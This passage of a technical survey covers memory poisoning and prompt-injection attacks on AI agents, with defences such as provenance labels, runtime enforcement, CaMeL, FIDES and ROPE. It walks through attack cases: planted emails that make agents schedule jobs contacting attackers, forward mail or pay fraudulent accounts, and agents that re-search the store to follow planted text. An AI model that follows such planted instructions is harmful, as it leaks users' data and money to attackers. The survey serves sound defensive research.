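Losing even one field can do harm. In an example from *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an attacker's text in a supplier's onboarding document gives a payment procedure valid until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details without the end date, and in July it pays an invoice into an obsolete account.

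When a new document arrives, the software compares its claims with the saved records, much as it compares retrieved documents with each other. If the values match, it can add the document as another source, unless the document only copied the original source. If they differ, it should keep both values until a further check gives the agent a reason to prefer one.

### Keeping up with changes

Similarity search often retrieves an outdated version of a record. *StaleBench* (Murshed, November 2026) collected 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rode for. The test adds every version of a fact to a memory in order, then queries the memory for the current one. On the 468 facts reserved for testing, similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53.0 per cent of the time. Every version names the same cyclist as the question, so similarity gives little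 reason to prefer the latest.

Putting the newer of the top two results first raised the share of correct first results from 46.4 to 92.5 per cent. But the model still received the old version as well, which greatly affected its answers. Murshed compared a method that kept old versions in the store with one that overwrote them. Both returned the same first result for every question, but Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, answered 32.7 per cent of questions correctly with the first method and 98.3 per cent with the second. When Murshed added the year to each statement, both methods scored 98.3 per cent. Dating every record is therefore an easy way to improve accuracy, as long as the dates are right.

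To overwrite an old version, the software must recognise that a new statement is about the same fact. When it matched full names, the first result was correct 97.2 per cent of the time, but this fell to 16.9 per cent when later statements used short forms, such as a surname alone. A matcher that tolerated partial names reached 71.4 per cent, or 83.1 per cent when it also matched the name in the question. A company can avoid some of these errors by filing records under a supplier number, though an incoming email may not include one.

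Murshed also tested several memory systems on 150 of the facts. Graphiti, an open-source product, correctly marked most outdated facts as invalid, but its default search didn't use those marks and returned the current version first for 34.7 per cent of questions. When the search used the marks, this rose to 83.3 per cent. A version of ERASE, a published method that edits old records as new facts arrive, reached 95.3 per cent with one model, but with a smaller model it sometimes deleted facts about people the new statement hadn't mentioned.

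In StaleBench's main tests, every statement is true when it arrives, so the newest one is always right. With untrusted documents, overwriting old records would let a single forged email erase the correct account number. Keeping the old record and marking it as replaced at least lets someone restore it.

A change can also affect other records. If the museum starts opening at eleven, a taxi booked for a quarter to ten is wrong too. Fan, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), using 234 long conversations and 322 questions. They designed most of the questions so that a common shortcut, such as trusting the most repeated value, gives a wrong answer. The best existing memory product answered 14.9 per cent of the questions correctly with Qwen3.5 9B and 19.9 per cent with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Putting the entire conversation in the prompt gave 14.9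 per cent with either model, so finding the facts was not the only difficulty.

The researchers' own system, StateMem, scored 23.3 and 36.3 per cent. It saves each record with its source and links to the records it depends on. When a record changes, a program marks the old version as superseded and flags everything that depends on it for rechecking, without calling a model again. On DeepSeek, marking superseded records raised the score from 17.4 to 29.8 per cent. The dependency flags helped with some questions, but overall the system did slightly better without them, at 37.3 per cent.

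Fan and colleagues treat StateMem's lead as an upper bound because its design matches the traps in their test. They also used small or inexpensive models with extended reasoning switched off. The low scores are still a good reason for builders to test both whether an agent can find its records and whether it uses them correctly.

### A document read today, an action weeks later

Memory also lets a hostile document affect sessions after the one in which the agent reads it. The agent may save a note from the document and act on the note weeks later, when the document is no longer in the prompt. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

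Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, describe an attack in which an email recommends a daily health check and includes a web address the attacker controls. The agent saves a summary of the email. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the check, and it schedules a job that contacts the attacker's address. A rule that only the owner may schedule jobs wouldn't stop the attack, because the owner did ask for the job. Maloyan and Namiot trace the attack through the code of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, but do not measure how often it would work.

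Chen and colleagues measured the whole sequence, from saving the text to acting on it. They ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, including GPT-5.5. The malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2 per cent of cases and caused the intended harm in a later session in 50.3 per cent. In every case the agent had already been given the attacker's text, so these figures don't reflect how hard it is to get the text to the agent.

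Saving a planted instruction and acting on it are separate events, and a test can easily miss the second. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, planted a false compliance rule requiring agents to forward emails to an outside address. In 40 runs where the user asked only for a draft, GPT-5.4 almost never sent any email and never sent one to the attacker. When the user supplied the text and asked the model to send it, the model sent the attacker a copy in all 20 runs.

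A poisoned record can do harm without containing an instruction. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added three false memories for each of 120 questions, written as ordinary conversation. One gave the wrong number of playlists in the user's music account. The false memories made up 1.2 per cent of the store but cut the share of correct answers from 85.0 to 30.0 per cent. A screening system that had caught 83.2 per cent of indirect injections in a separate test accepted all 360 false memories.

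### How a summary changes who seems to be speaking

In most memory systems, a model condenses conversations into short notes and merges notes on the same topic. This process, called consolidation, saves space but can remove evidence of where a claim came from and how certain it was.

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) shows this happening without an attacker. In one test, a colleague called Alice really had been an administrator, but the agent never saw the session in which she lost that status. Two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, kept the old remark as a plain fact. Alice no longer had the right to make the test requests, but an agent using the stored notes granted 69 per cent of them with Mem0 and 75 per cent with LangMem. When the correction was in the same conversation, both products updated the note and the agent granted none of the requests. These tests were small, with four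 sessions for each condition.

Kwon then varied the wording of the note. Five models granted 81 per cent of requests when the note flatly stated that Alice was an administrator, and the same share when it falsely cited a "system of record". When the note included the word "probably", they granted between 0 and 40 per cent. The models responded much more to how confident the note sounded than to its stated source, and a model that shortens a sentence can easily make it sound more confident.

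Consolidation can also make outside text look like the user's own habits. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, describe a web page that recommends a procedure and a summary that records it as the user's own workflow. They call this provenance laundering. In one set of cases, a small model's summaries gave outside text this false authority 99.0 per cent of the time, although only 8.3 per cent of the attacks succeeded in the following task. Memory can therefore contain many mislabelled notes even when few attacks succeed in one later task.

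Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, isolated the effect with 350 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the user states a fact or preference in one conversation, while in the other the same claim comes only from a tool, a document or the assistant. They tested seven ways of writing memories, most based on well-known products, with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some notes gave the non-user claims more authority than their source allowed. The remaining combination saved none of those claims.

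On average, the systems left out 74.0 per cent of these claims, saved 17.8 per cent with too much authority and saved only 8.2 per cent with the right limits. About two-thirds of the saved claims had therefore gained undue authority. Without source labels, agents acted on 50.3 per cent of the claims they should have left alone and 49.4 per cent of those the user had authorised, so they effectively could not tell the two kinds apart.

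### Carrying the source through every rewrite

The published remedy treats notes like the chunks in a document store. Each carries its source in a field that the model cannot edit, and the software copies that field whenever the model rewrites a note. Maloyan and Namiot keep the set of all sources that contributed to a record. In simplified form, if the software makes record *r* from items *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, and *S* is the set of sources behind an item, then

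$$S(r) = S(b_1) \cup S(b_2) \cup \dots \cup S(b_n)$$

A summary of an email still lists the email, and so does a summary of that summary. Xu and colleagues add a rule about authority. For a claim *q* in memory *m*, supported by observations *o*ᵢ,

$$\text{auth}(q,m) \preceq \min_i \,\text{auth}(o_i)$$

The symbol ⪯ means "no higher than", so rewriting a claim can never give it more authority than its weakest source. The levels of authority, from lowest to highest, are unknown text, outside text, trusted tools, the user's history, user-confirmed claims and system settings. Only a confirmation that the software itself recorded can raise a claim's level, so a note containing the words "the user confirmed this" stays at the level it already had.

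The rule applies to each claim in a note separately. Suppose a note combines the user's preference for morning visits with a forum post's claim that the museum opens at noon. The preference keeps the user's authority, while the opening time has only the forum poster's. Zhan and colleagues tested a cruder version that gave every memory the lowest authority in the batch. Unauthorised actions fell to 5.1 per cent, but successful legitimate actions also fell.

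Existing systems may have no reliable source field to copy. Zhan and colleagues had a model pick the message that best supported each note, then used ordinary code to label the note according to who wrote that message. The labels matched the reference labels for 98.7 per cent of 4,453 notes. In a full run with Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the labels cut unauthorised actions from 16.9 per cent to none and left legitimate task success at about 40 per cent. Recording the source at the time of reading is safer, because an attacker might still try to mislead the model that picks the message.

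Xu and colleagues checked each risky action against their records before it ran, and no unauthorised action passed as long as the labels were correct. When they forged 10 per cent of the confirmations, 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded. When a fifth of the provenance was missing, no attack succeeded, but the success rate of legitimate actions fell to 81.4 per cent.

### Labels and enforcement over 60 sessions

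Once a record has a source label, the software can show the label to the model and rely on the model to handle the record carefully, or it can enforce the label itself. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, late November 2026) compares the two approaches on six current models and measures the drawbacks of each when there is no attack.

Each run simulates 60 sessions of an office assistant that keeps payment accounts and contacts for twenty invented companies. The user states 20 details, and another 15 legitimate details appear only in outside documents. Other documents contain 30 planted items: ten standing instructions to copy material to an outside address, ten statements that contradict something the user said, and ten details the user never gave. A request that depends on the same topic follows 1 to 40 sessions later. Each model faced 150 planted items over five runs.

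In the undefended version, records don't list their source, and every five sessions the software merges records on the same topic and keeps the newest value. In the labelled version, the software marks user statements as trusted. It marks anything the model writes as untrusted if the model has already read an outside document in that session. Untrusted records expire after 20 sessions. The model can see the labels, but nothing makes it follow them.

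The enforced version adds rules in the surrounding software (the runtime). An untrusted record can't start an action until the user confirms its value, and the user's own statements outrank other records. The runtime never merges trusted records with untrusted ones. A simulated user approves every correct value and mistakenly approves one planted value in ten.

The table gives the percentage of planted items that succeeded, then the percentage of requests the agent completed correctly without involving the user when there was no attacker.

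| Model | Attacks: undefended | Attacks: labels | Attacks: enforced | Unaided: undefended | Unaided: labels | Unaided: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 | 100 | 93 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 | 95 | 82 | 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 | 98 | 90 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70 | 86 |
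| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 89 | 75 | 86 |

Most of the difference between undefended models arose when they read the documents. Llama saved something from every planted document, while Haiku saved only 6 per cent of the planted items. The other five models saved something from 12 per cent of the bluntly worded documents, such as those telling the agent to ignore an earlier setting, but from 53 per cent of the plainly worded ones. The same caution led GPT-6 Luna to save none of the eight legitimate payment accounts that arrived in outside documents.

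Labeling records as trusted or untrusted worked well for four models. When a request required an action and only untrusted records were available, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku did not use them in any of 566 cases, while Terra used them in 145 of 214 cases and Llama in 347 of 349. When both a trusted and an untrusted record were in view and a model used one, it chose the trusted one in all 990 cases, including those with Llama. Confirmed records thus protect an agent where warnings about bad records may not.

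With enforcement, no planted item succeeded on five models. On Llama, 4.7 per cent succeeded, all because the simulated user approved them. When that user approved half of the planted values, the figure rose to 15.3 per cent. Models that declined to use untrusted records avoided this problem because they never proposed a planted value for the user to approve.

The figure of 86 per cent is the same for every model because of how Motwani built the test. Each of the 15 legitimate outside details needed one exchange with the user the first time an action relied on it. After that, the software treated the detail as the user's own, so 15 of the 105 requests (14 per cent) needed the user. The number of exchanges therefore grows with the number of outside details an agent relies on. If the same 15 details had been used across 1,000 requests, only 1.5 per cent would have needed the user.

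Surprisingly, Gemini interrupted most users more often when the software labeled records as trusted or untrusted but did not enforce the labels. After a user answered a question, the software merged the answer with an untrusted record on the same topic and marked the result untrusted, so Gemini asked again. More than half of its exchanges with the user in this version concerned something the user had already supplied. Keeping trusted and untrusted records separate eliminated these repeated questions.

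Motwani's planted texts were simple, fixed templates that didn't adapt to the defence, so the undefended and labelled results are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve. The enforcement rules don't depend on an attack's wording, but they do depend on the person who approves requests. The simulated user always knew the right answer when asked, whereas a real user might look it up in the attacker's email. The tasks were also synthetic, and the software found records by an exact topic code, which avoids the search errors in StaleBench.

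Labels also helped unevenly in other studies. Zhan and colleagues found that correct labels reduced the rate of unauthorised actions from 50.3 to 5.8 per cent on average, but only to 33.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini. The average was 40.5 per cent when the source was mentioned only in the note's text. In Kwon's access test, marking a memory "unverified" had no effect on two of five models. A model update can change how an agent treats labels, so builders who rely on them have to test each new version.

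### Filtering, ranking and removing the memory tool

Enforcement in Motwani's study covers only actions. A request for a draft could still use a planted value, and the same would be true of an answer about opening hours. Protecting answers requires some control over which records the model reads, which is what Karunanidhi tested in August 2026. The memory system in that study ranks records by a weighted sum of similarity and trust:

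$$\text{score} = w_s \cdot \text{sim} + w_t \cdot \tau + \dots$$

The trust value *τ* is 0.7 for the user's conversations and 0 for untrusted text, and the remaining terms are minor. A trusted record ranks above an untrusted one only if the untrusted record's lead in similarity is less than 0.7*w*ₜ/*w*ₛ. With the product's default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, that limit is 0.175. The planted memories were worded like the questions and had a lead of 0.32, so the defence raised accuracy only from 30.0 to 31.7 per cent.

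Changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45 raised the limit to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5 per cent. But when Karunanidhi marked the genuine evidence as untrusted and planted nothing, these weights kept all of it from the model, and accuracy fell from 85.8 to 4.2 per cent. Karunanidhi suggests capping the number of untrusted records in the results, but has not tested this. A cap would let a supplier's email reach the model without letting copies of it fill the prompt.

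Leong's study, first published in May 2026, compares six defences on nine open models chosen because they were vulnerable. Half of its 5,040 runs included an attack. Two filters inspected the user's message and never received the planted document. Two others, both small, inspected the retrieved documents but didn't flag it, though three frontier models did in a separate test. Adding security rules to the system prompt protected none of the models whose undefended results Leong could reproduce.

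The only defence that worked was removing the tool that reads saved records, which cut attack success to zero on eight of the nine models. Leong could not reproduce the ninth model's result. Removing the tool also takes away most of the benefit of having a memory, but the experiment doesn't measure that loss because its ordinary task needed no saved records. The defence can also fail if the model searches the document store again. In a follow-up, three models did this, found the planted document and followed it, and the attack succeeded 32.5 to 97.5 per cent of the time.

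In an earlier version, a fault in the memory tool lowered the attack rates for frontier models. A revision in October 2026 corrected the fault, and in the corrected tests, 7 of 29 hosted models sent the attacker an email in at least nine runs out of ten. The corrected results replace the earlier figures for these models.

### What to store and when to ask

A builder can reduce the risk by saving less, but the agent will then forget useful things. The systems that Zhan and colleagues tested already lost 38.5 per cent of the claims that users had stated themselves. A more selective rule would save facts from outside documents along with their source, but never save standing instructions from those documents. Motwani's workload included no legitimate instructions of this kind, so it doesn't show how much useful information the agent would lose under this rule.

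Keeping the original wording also helps because it preserves words such as "probably". When Kwon stored conversations word for word, no tentative remarks turned into confident facts, whereas Mem0 and LangMem converted all of them. Storing the exact wording protects against honest mistakes more than attacks, since an attacker can write with confidence.

In Motwani's design, the agent asks the user about an outside fact when an action first depends on it, and shows the user its source. This avoids questions about facts that the agent never uses. The approved value then counts as the user's own statement, so one careless approval can affect many later payments. Maloyan and Namiot propose approvals that cover one exact action, work once and expire. This limits the damage from a mistake, but the agent has to ask more often, and people who receive too many requests may stop reading them. A builder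 could use single-use approvals for payments and lasting ones for details that do little harm if wrong.

With a second reliable source to check, an agent can make some decisions without asking a person. Kwon told agents to distrust their memory, and they passed every decision to a person, even when the memory was correct. When the agents could also check an official staff directory, the three models tested made every decision correctly without asking anyone. The directory was always right in this test, but a real one would need its own protection from untrusted edits.

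### Expiry and repair

An expiry date limits how long a planted record can stay in memory, but it also removes true facts. With Motwani's limit of 20 sessions, Sonnet, Gemini and Llama could not find the detail they needed for 1 to 4 per cent of requests, compared with none in the undefended version. A single limit suits few kinds of fact, since a museum's holiday hours should expire after the holiday but a supplier's account might stay the same for ten years. For long-lasting facts, the software could flag an old record for rechecking instead of deleting it, much as StateMem does when something the record depends on changes.

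If a source turns out to be malicious, the software should remove everything that came from it, including later summaries. If each record keeps its full set of sources, the software can find every record whose set includes the bad document. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew all the documents that carried planted items. Between 67 and 93 per cent of the planted items that models had saved remained in the undefended version, because its records didn't list a source, while none remained in the version with labels.

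*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, found that removing records that came from untrusted sources was the best of seven repair methods. It scored 0.64 on the paper's recovery measure, while detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, close to doing nothing. When a bad instruction was mixed into a legitimate record, no automatic method could remove it without also losing the good part. The system sets such records aside for a person to review.

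Removing too much is a common failure. Chen and colleagues asked agents to clean up their memories and counted a repair as successful only if the malicious content was gone and every required legitimate record survived. Repairs succeeded in 56.1 per cent of poisoned cases. Motwani did not measure what legitimate memory was lost, but the labels in that study covered whole sessions, so a true fact noted in the same session as a planted document would be removed with it. Recording sources for each claim would avoid this but require more careful bookkeeping.

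Deleting a false memory can also leave the agent without the correct information. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that misread the label on a button, then saved the mistake as an observation, a factual statement and a short answer. Deleting all three records did not recover the correct label. The paper's method also repeated the steps that had depended on those records, which produced correct replacements and left unrelated memories unchanged.

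The builder also has to remove the original document from the document store, or the agent may read it again and save the same claim, as Leong's follow-up suggests. Cleaning the memory doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken because of it. In Maloyan and Namiot's example, the scheduled job would keep contacting the attacker's address after the note about the health check was deleted, until someone cancelled the job.

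## Restricting what untrusted text can make the agent do

Some defences use ordinary software to limit what a language model can do once someone has confused it. They are based on David C's view of the model as a deputy that outsiders can confuse. In Maloyan and Namiot's example, such a limit could have prevented the agent from scheduling a job that contacts an unfamiliar address, so nobody would have needed to find and cancel the job.

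Security engineers plan these limits with source–sink analysis, which OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. A source is anything through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a sink is an action that becomes dangerous under that influence. An attacker needs both, so a stranger's email can't make the agent leak a file if the agent has no way to send anything, and an email-sending tool is fairly safe if only the user can influence its use. The builder looks for each source–sink pair and puts a restriction between the two.

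Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) write in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe an email and calendar assistant that attackers want to use to leak private data, send messages in the user's name, or hide a message from the user. The table shows how a builder might protect a similar assistant that can also pay bills.

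| Source | Action | Restriction between them |
|---|---|---|
| Text of an incoming email | Sending an email | The recipient must come from the user's request or saved contacts |
| Attached invoice | Paying a bill | The account must match one the company has confirmed |
| Calendar invitation from outside | Deleting or moving messages | The agent may delete only messages the user has identified |
| Web page linked in an email | Opening another web address | Software blocks the request, or asks the user, if it would carry private data |
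| Any of these | Answering the user | None of the above applies, because the agent calls no tool |

OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds and deals all day with people who may be lying. The worker's employer trains them to spot lies but also uses software to cap the refunds.

### Fewer tools and narrower permissions

Least privilege is an old rule of computer security that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. In the strictest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads what they return. This keeps documents from influencing the agent, but it also means the agent can't use them to answer questions.

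In a looser design, a model chooses the tools for a request before work starts, and the harness removes the rest. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, found that this cut the number of successful injections on AgentDojo from 152 to 20. The restriction is coarse, because an assistant that needs to send one message can still send any message to anyone.

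Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, restrict the arguments of each call as well as the tools. Their system keeps a policy, a list of permitted calls such as "post to Slack, but only to this user". A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the two versions. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* permits, a change takes effect automatically when

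$$A(P_{\text{new}}) \subseteq A(P_{\text{old}})$$

Any change that permits a new call needs approval.

Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the policy permits only a search for that email. One task on the list is to send the user a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack, which someone must approve. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow posts only to that recipient, without requiring approval. If instructions injected in one of the emails then trick the model into trying to add a tool for sending email, the solver flags this as a new permission, and the approver can refuse it.

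With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent and largely preserved the agent's ordinary performance. Only 6 per cent of the policy changes added permissions, and the main tests approved these additions automatically to imitate a careless user. The 1.0 per cent rate therefore mostly reflects how rarely the attacks fooled the model that wrote the policies. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded.

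### Planning before reading

An agent can also commit to its actions before it reads anything untrusted, a design known as plan-then-execute. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The assistant plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can still change the text of the email, but it can't add a third call or change the recipient, because the plan already fixes both.

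*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds the same limit in a formal analysis of agents with fixed plans. An injection cannot add a call, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. Some permitted calls are also dangerous with the wrong arguments. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an assistant whose plan includes finding and moving files could move private files to a public drive.

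Other requests can't be planned in advance because the right plan depends on text the agent hasn't read yet. For example, the user might ask the agent to follow the steps in John's email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email and calendar assistant will very rarely need to handle such requests, but the to-do list from Alice suggests that they may come up more often than that.

### A reader without tools

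In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between a privileged model, which plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. Software stores the quarantined model's output in a variable, such as *summary*. The privileged model can then have the software show *summary* to the user without reading its contents.

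Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a version for large numbers of documents. To collect this month's invoices, for example, the system gives each file to a separate model, which may only answer yes or no to whether the file is an invoice. Instructions in a hostile file can get that file included, but they can't affect the decision about any other file. RobustRAG isolates retrieved passages for the same reason.

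The two-model design is still open to attack. If the privileged model's plan includes looking up Bob's email address, a planted instruction can make the quarantined model return someone else's address. The software then sends the message meant for Bob to the wrong person, even though it followed every step of the plan.

### Tracking where each value came from

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their system, CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a written policy.

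In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) follows a harmless request through the system. The user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

| Step | What happens | What the interpreter records or checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The privileged model turns the request into a three-line program | Nothing yet, since no untrusted text has arrived |
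| 2 | The first line fetches the last email | The policy always allows this call, and the interpreter tags the email as outside text |
| 3 | The second line has the quarantined model find Bob's address | The result must be an email address, and it inherits the email's tag |
| 4 | The third line sends the reminder | A known, trusted address passes, and for any other the interpreter can ask the user |

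If the email contains a planted instruction, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can return only an address. A stranger's address would fail the check in the last step, so the user could stop the message.

The first version of the CaMeL paper, from March 2025, reported that the system completed 67 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in force. A June revision raised the figure to 77 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. CaMeL also stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025).

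Later tests by other researchers gave very different figures for how many ordinary tasks CaMeL completes. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30 per cent). In *APEX* (2026), it completed 76 per cent of them, and 1.1 per cent of attacks succeeded. The two teams adapted CaMeL's code separately, which may explain part of the gap. *APEX* also reports that 13.8 per cent of attacks succeeded against CaMeL on ASB, a benchmark that places attackers' tools among the legitimate ones.

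Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *ROPE* that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn. Many of the benchmark's tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, but CaMeL writes its program in advance, so it can change course only if the program already includes the right branch.

CaMeL checks its policies as the program runs, so a long task can fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before it starts, using rules such as

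$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{pay} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

**AG** means "at every point on every possible path", and a tainted value is one derived from untrusted text. If a program takes a supplier's account number from an email, the checker would find that it breaks this rule before the agent opens the email. The checker returns the path that breaks the rule, so the privileged model can write a better program. The checker treats loops approximately, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

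Tags that follow data can still miss information that leaks through which action a program takes. If a program makes one call when a private value is 1 and another when it is 0, anyone who can observe the call learns the value, even though the program never sent it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* demonstrates this for CaMeL-style tags.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents pass work to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL. One agent included a summary of untrusted text in its request to another, and the second agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions. A similar error occurs when memory systems rewrite outside text as if it described the user's own habits.

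Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending instructions and data through separate channels. On their benchmark, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the separate channels. The benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance and few exploited the gap, but an attacker who knew about it could target it.

### Labels for an agent that plans as it goes

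FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies similar tracking to an agent that chooses each step after seeing the last result. Every piece of data has a label. Let *R*(*x*) be the people who may read *x*, and *W*(*x*) the people who could have written part of it. If the agent combines *x* and *y* into a new text *z*, then

$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y), \qquad W(z) = W(x) \cup W(y)$$

If Ann and Bob may read one file, and Bob and Cara may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both. The summary's possible authors include everyone who may have written either file, just as a memory record's sources accumulate.

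FIDES checks two main policies before a tool call. One permits an action with serious effects only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. The other permits a message only if every recipient is already allowed to read the information in it.

The first policy soon blocks an ordinary agent, because everything the agent does after reading one untrusted email counts as influenced. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables and shows the planning model only the rest. Suppose the user asks the agent to find a meeting request in the last three emails and add the meeting to the calendar. A quarantined model returns yes or no, and the planning model receives only that answer. A second query puts the date, time and participants in a variable, which goes directly to the calendar tool. The builder can make an exception for the yes-or-no answer because it is too short to carry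 an instruction, although a hostile email can still cause the wrong answer or supply the wrong date.

The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed in each of the benchmark's four settings.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
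| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding text in variables let the agent complete some of the tasks it had failed because of the policies, except in the travel setting, where the policies hadn't reduced task completion. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 16 per cent more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with policies. The researchers left the restricted answer formats out of these tests, so the figures don't measure how well the yes-or-no method works.

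With the policies on, Costa and colleagues count no successful attacks against FIDES, meaning that no attack broke a policy. AgentDojo's scoring counted three, which the researchers rejected after inspecting them. Across all the agents they tested, the rejected cases included actions that the policies allow and attacks that changed only the agent's text.

### Stopping private data on the way out

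OpenAI's Safe Url protects one kind of sink, the transmission to a third party of information ChatGPT learned in the conversation. When it detects that ChatGPT is about to send such information, it either shows the information to the user and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI applies the same mechanism to page visits in its Atlas browser and searches in Deep Research. OpenAI writes that the model refuses in most of the attacks the company knows about and that Safe Url is for the rest, but it gives no detection rate.

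A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers from a company's emails and files, shows what can happen without such a restriction. According to Microsoft's advisory, CVE-2025-32711, an unauthorised attacker could use command injection to disclose information over a network. Aim Labs, a security research group, found the flaw and named it EchoLeak, and Microsoft disclosed and patched it in June 2025.

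An email from outside the company could influence Copilot while it had access to internal data, and that data could then leave the company without the user's approval. Reading email and producing output were both normal features, but the system had no reliable way to stop an outsider's text from determining where internal data went.

A check on outgoing data would do little for the invoice agent, since a payment to a fraudster's account need not reveal anything private.

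### Letting some outside values through

Many legitimate tasks depend on a value from an outside source, such as an address in a colleague's email. ROPE (Ma et al., August 2026) determines which sources may supply which values for each request.

Before the agent reads anything, a model called the router reads the user's request and some trusted account details. It assigns a rule to every sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment. The agent then works without a fixed plan, but software permits a call that changes or sends something only if

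$$x_p \in \text{Adm}(m_p) \quad \text{for every sensitive argument } p$$

Here *x*ₚ is the proposed value, *m*ₚ is the rule for that argument, and Adm is the set of values the rule accepts. Most rules accept a value only if it appears in full in a trusted source. That source can be the user's request, a message from a sender whom the user named and the email system has authenticated, or the user's own protected records. The check doesn't use a language model, so rewording an attack can't change whether a given value is accepted.

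In one test, the user asks the agent to download a document that Lily shared by email, summarise it and send her the summary. The router lists Lily as a source, so the software accepts her address from her authenticated email. An earlier defence, DRIFT, had to guess her address from the request alone, and sent the summary to the wrong one.

With GPT-4o mini on AgentDyn, ROPE reduced attack success from 49.6 to 0.3 per cent. The agent completed 36.7 per cent of ordinary tasks with ROPE, 46.7 per cent without a defence and 6.7 per cent with Progent. ROPE also held up well against attacks that adapted to it. The study's four agent models are all well behind current ones, which may complete more tasks under the same rules.

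Most of the legitimate calls that ROPE refused contained a value found only in untrusted text. In one task, the user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill using the instructions in the bill. The account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE refused the payment.

ROPE would also refuse the stationery supplier's new account, genuine or not, if the rule accepted only accounts in the company's records. Once someone had phoned the supplier to confirm the new account and added it to the records, ROPE would allow the payment.

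The results also depend on which model serves as the router. The main tests used Claude Opus 4.8. When Gemini 3 Flash replaced it, 5.8 per cent of attacks succeeded because Gemini loosened many more rules. When routers were forbidden to loosen the default rules, no attacks succeeded, but with the cheaper routers the agent completed only 15 to 18 per cent of ordinary tasks.

*APEX*, from October 2026, describes a system of the same name that also sets permissions before the agent reads untrusted text. A model turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and how their arguments may depend on what the agent reads. For example, if the user asks for the cheapest of several hotels, the contract can require the agent to book the one with the lowest price in the search results.

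The system also replaces some values in untrusted text with unique markers, such as an email address or account number that the task has no reason to use. If a marker appears in a proposed action, the agent has used information it had no permission to use, so the software stops the call. The agent can then continue from a version of its work without the suspect text.

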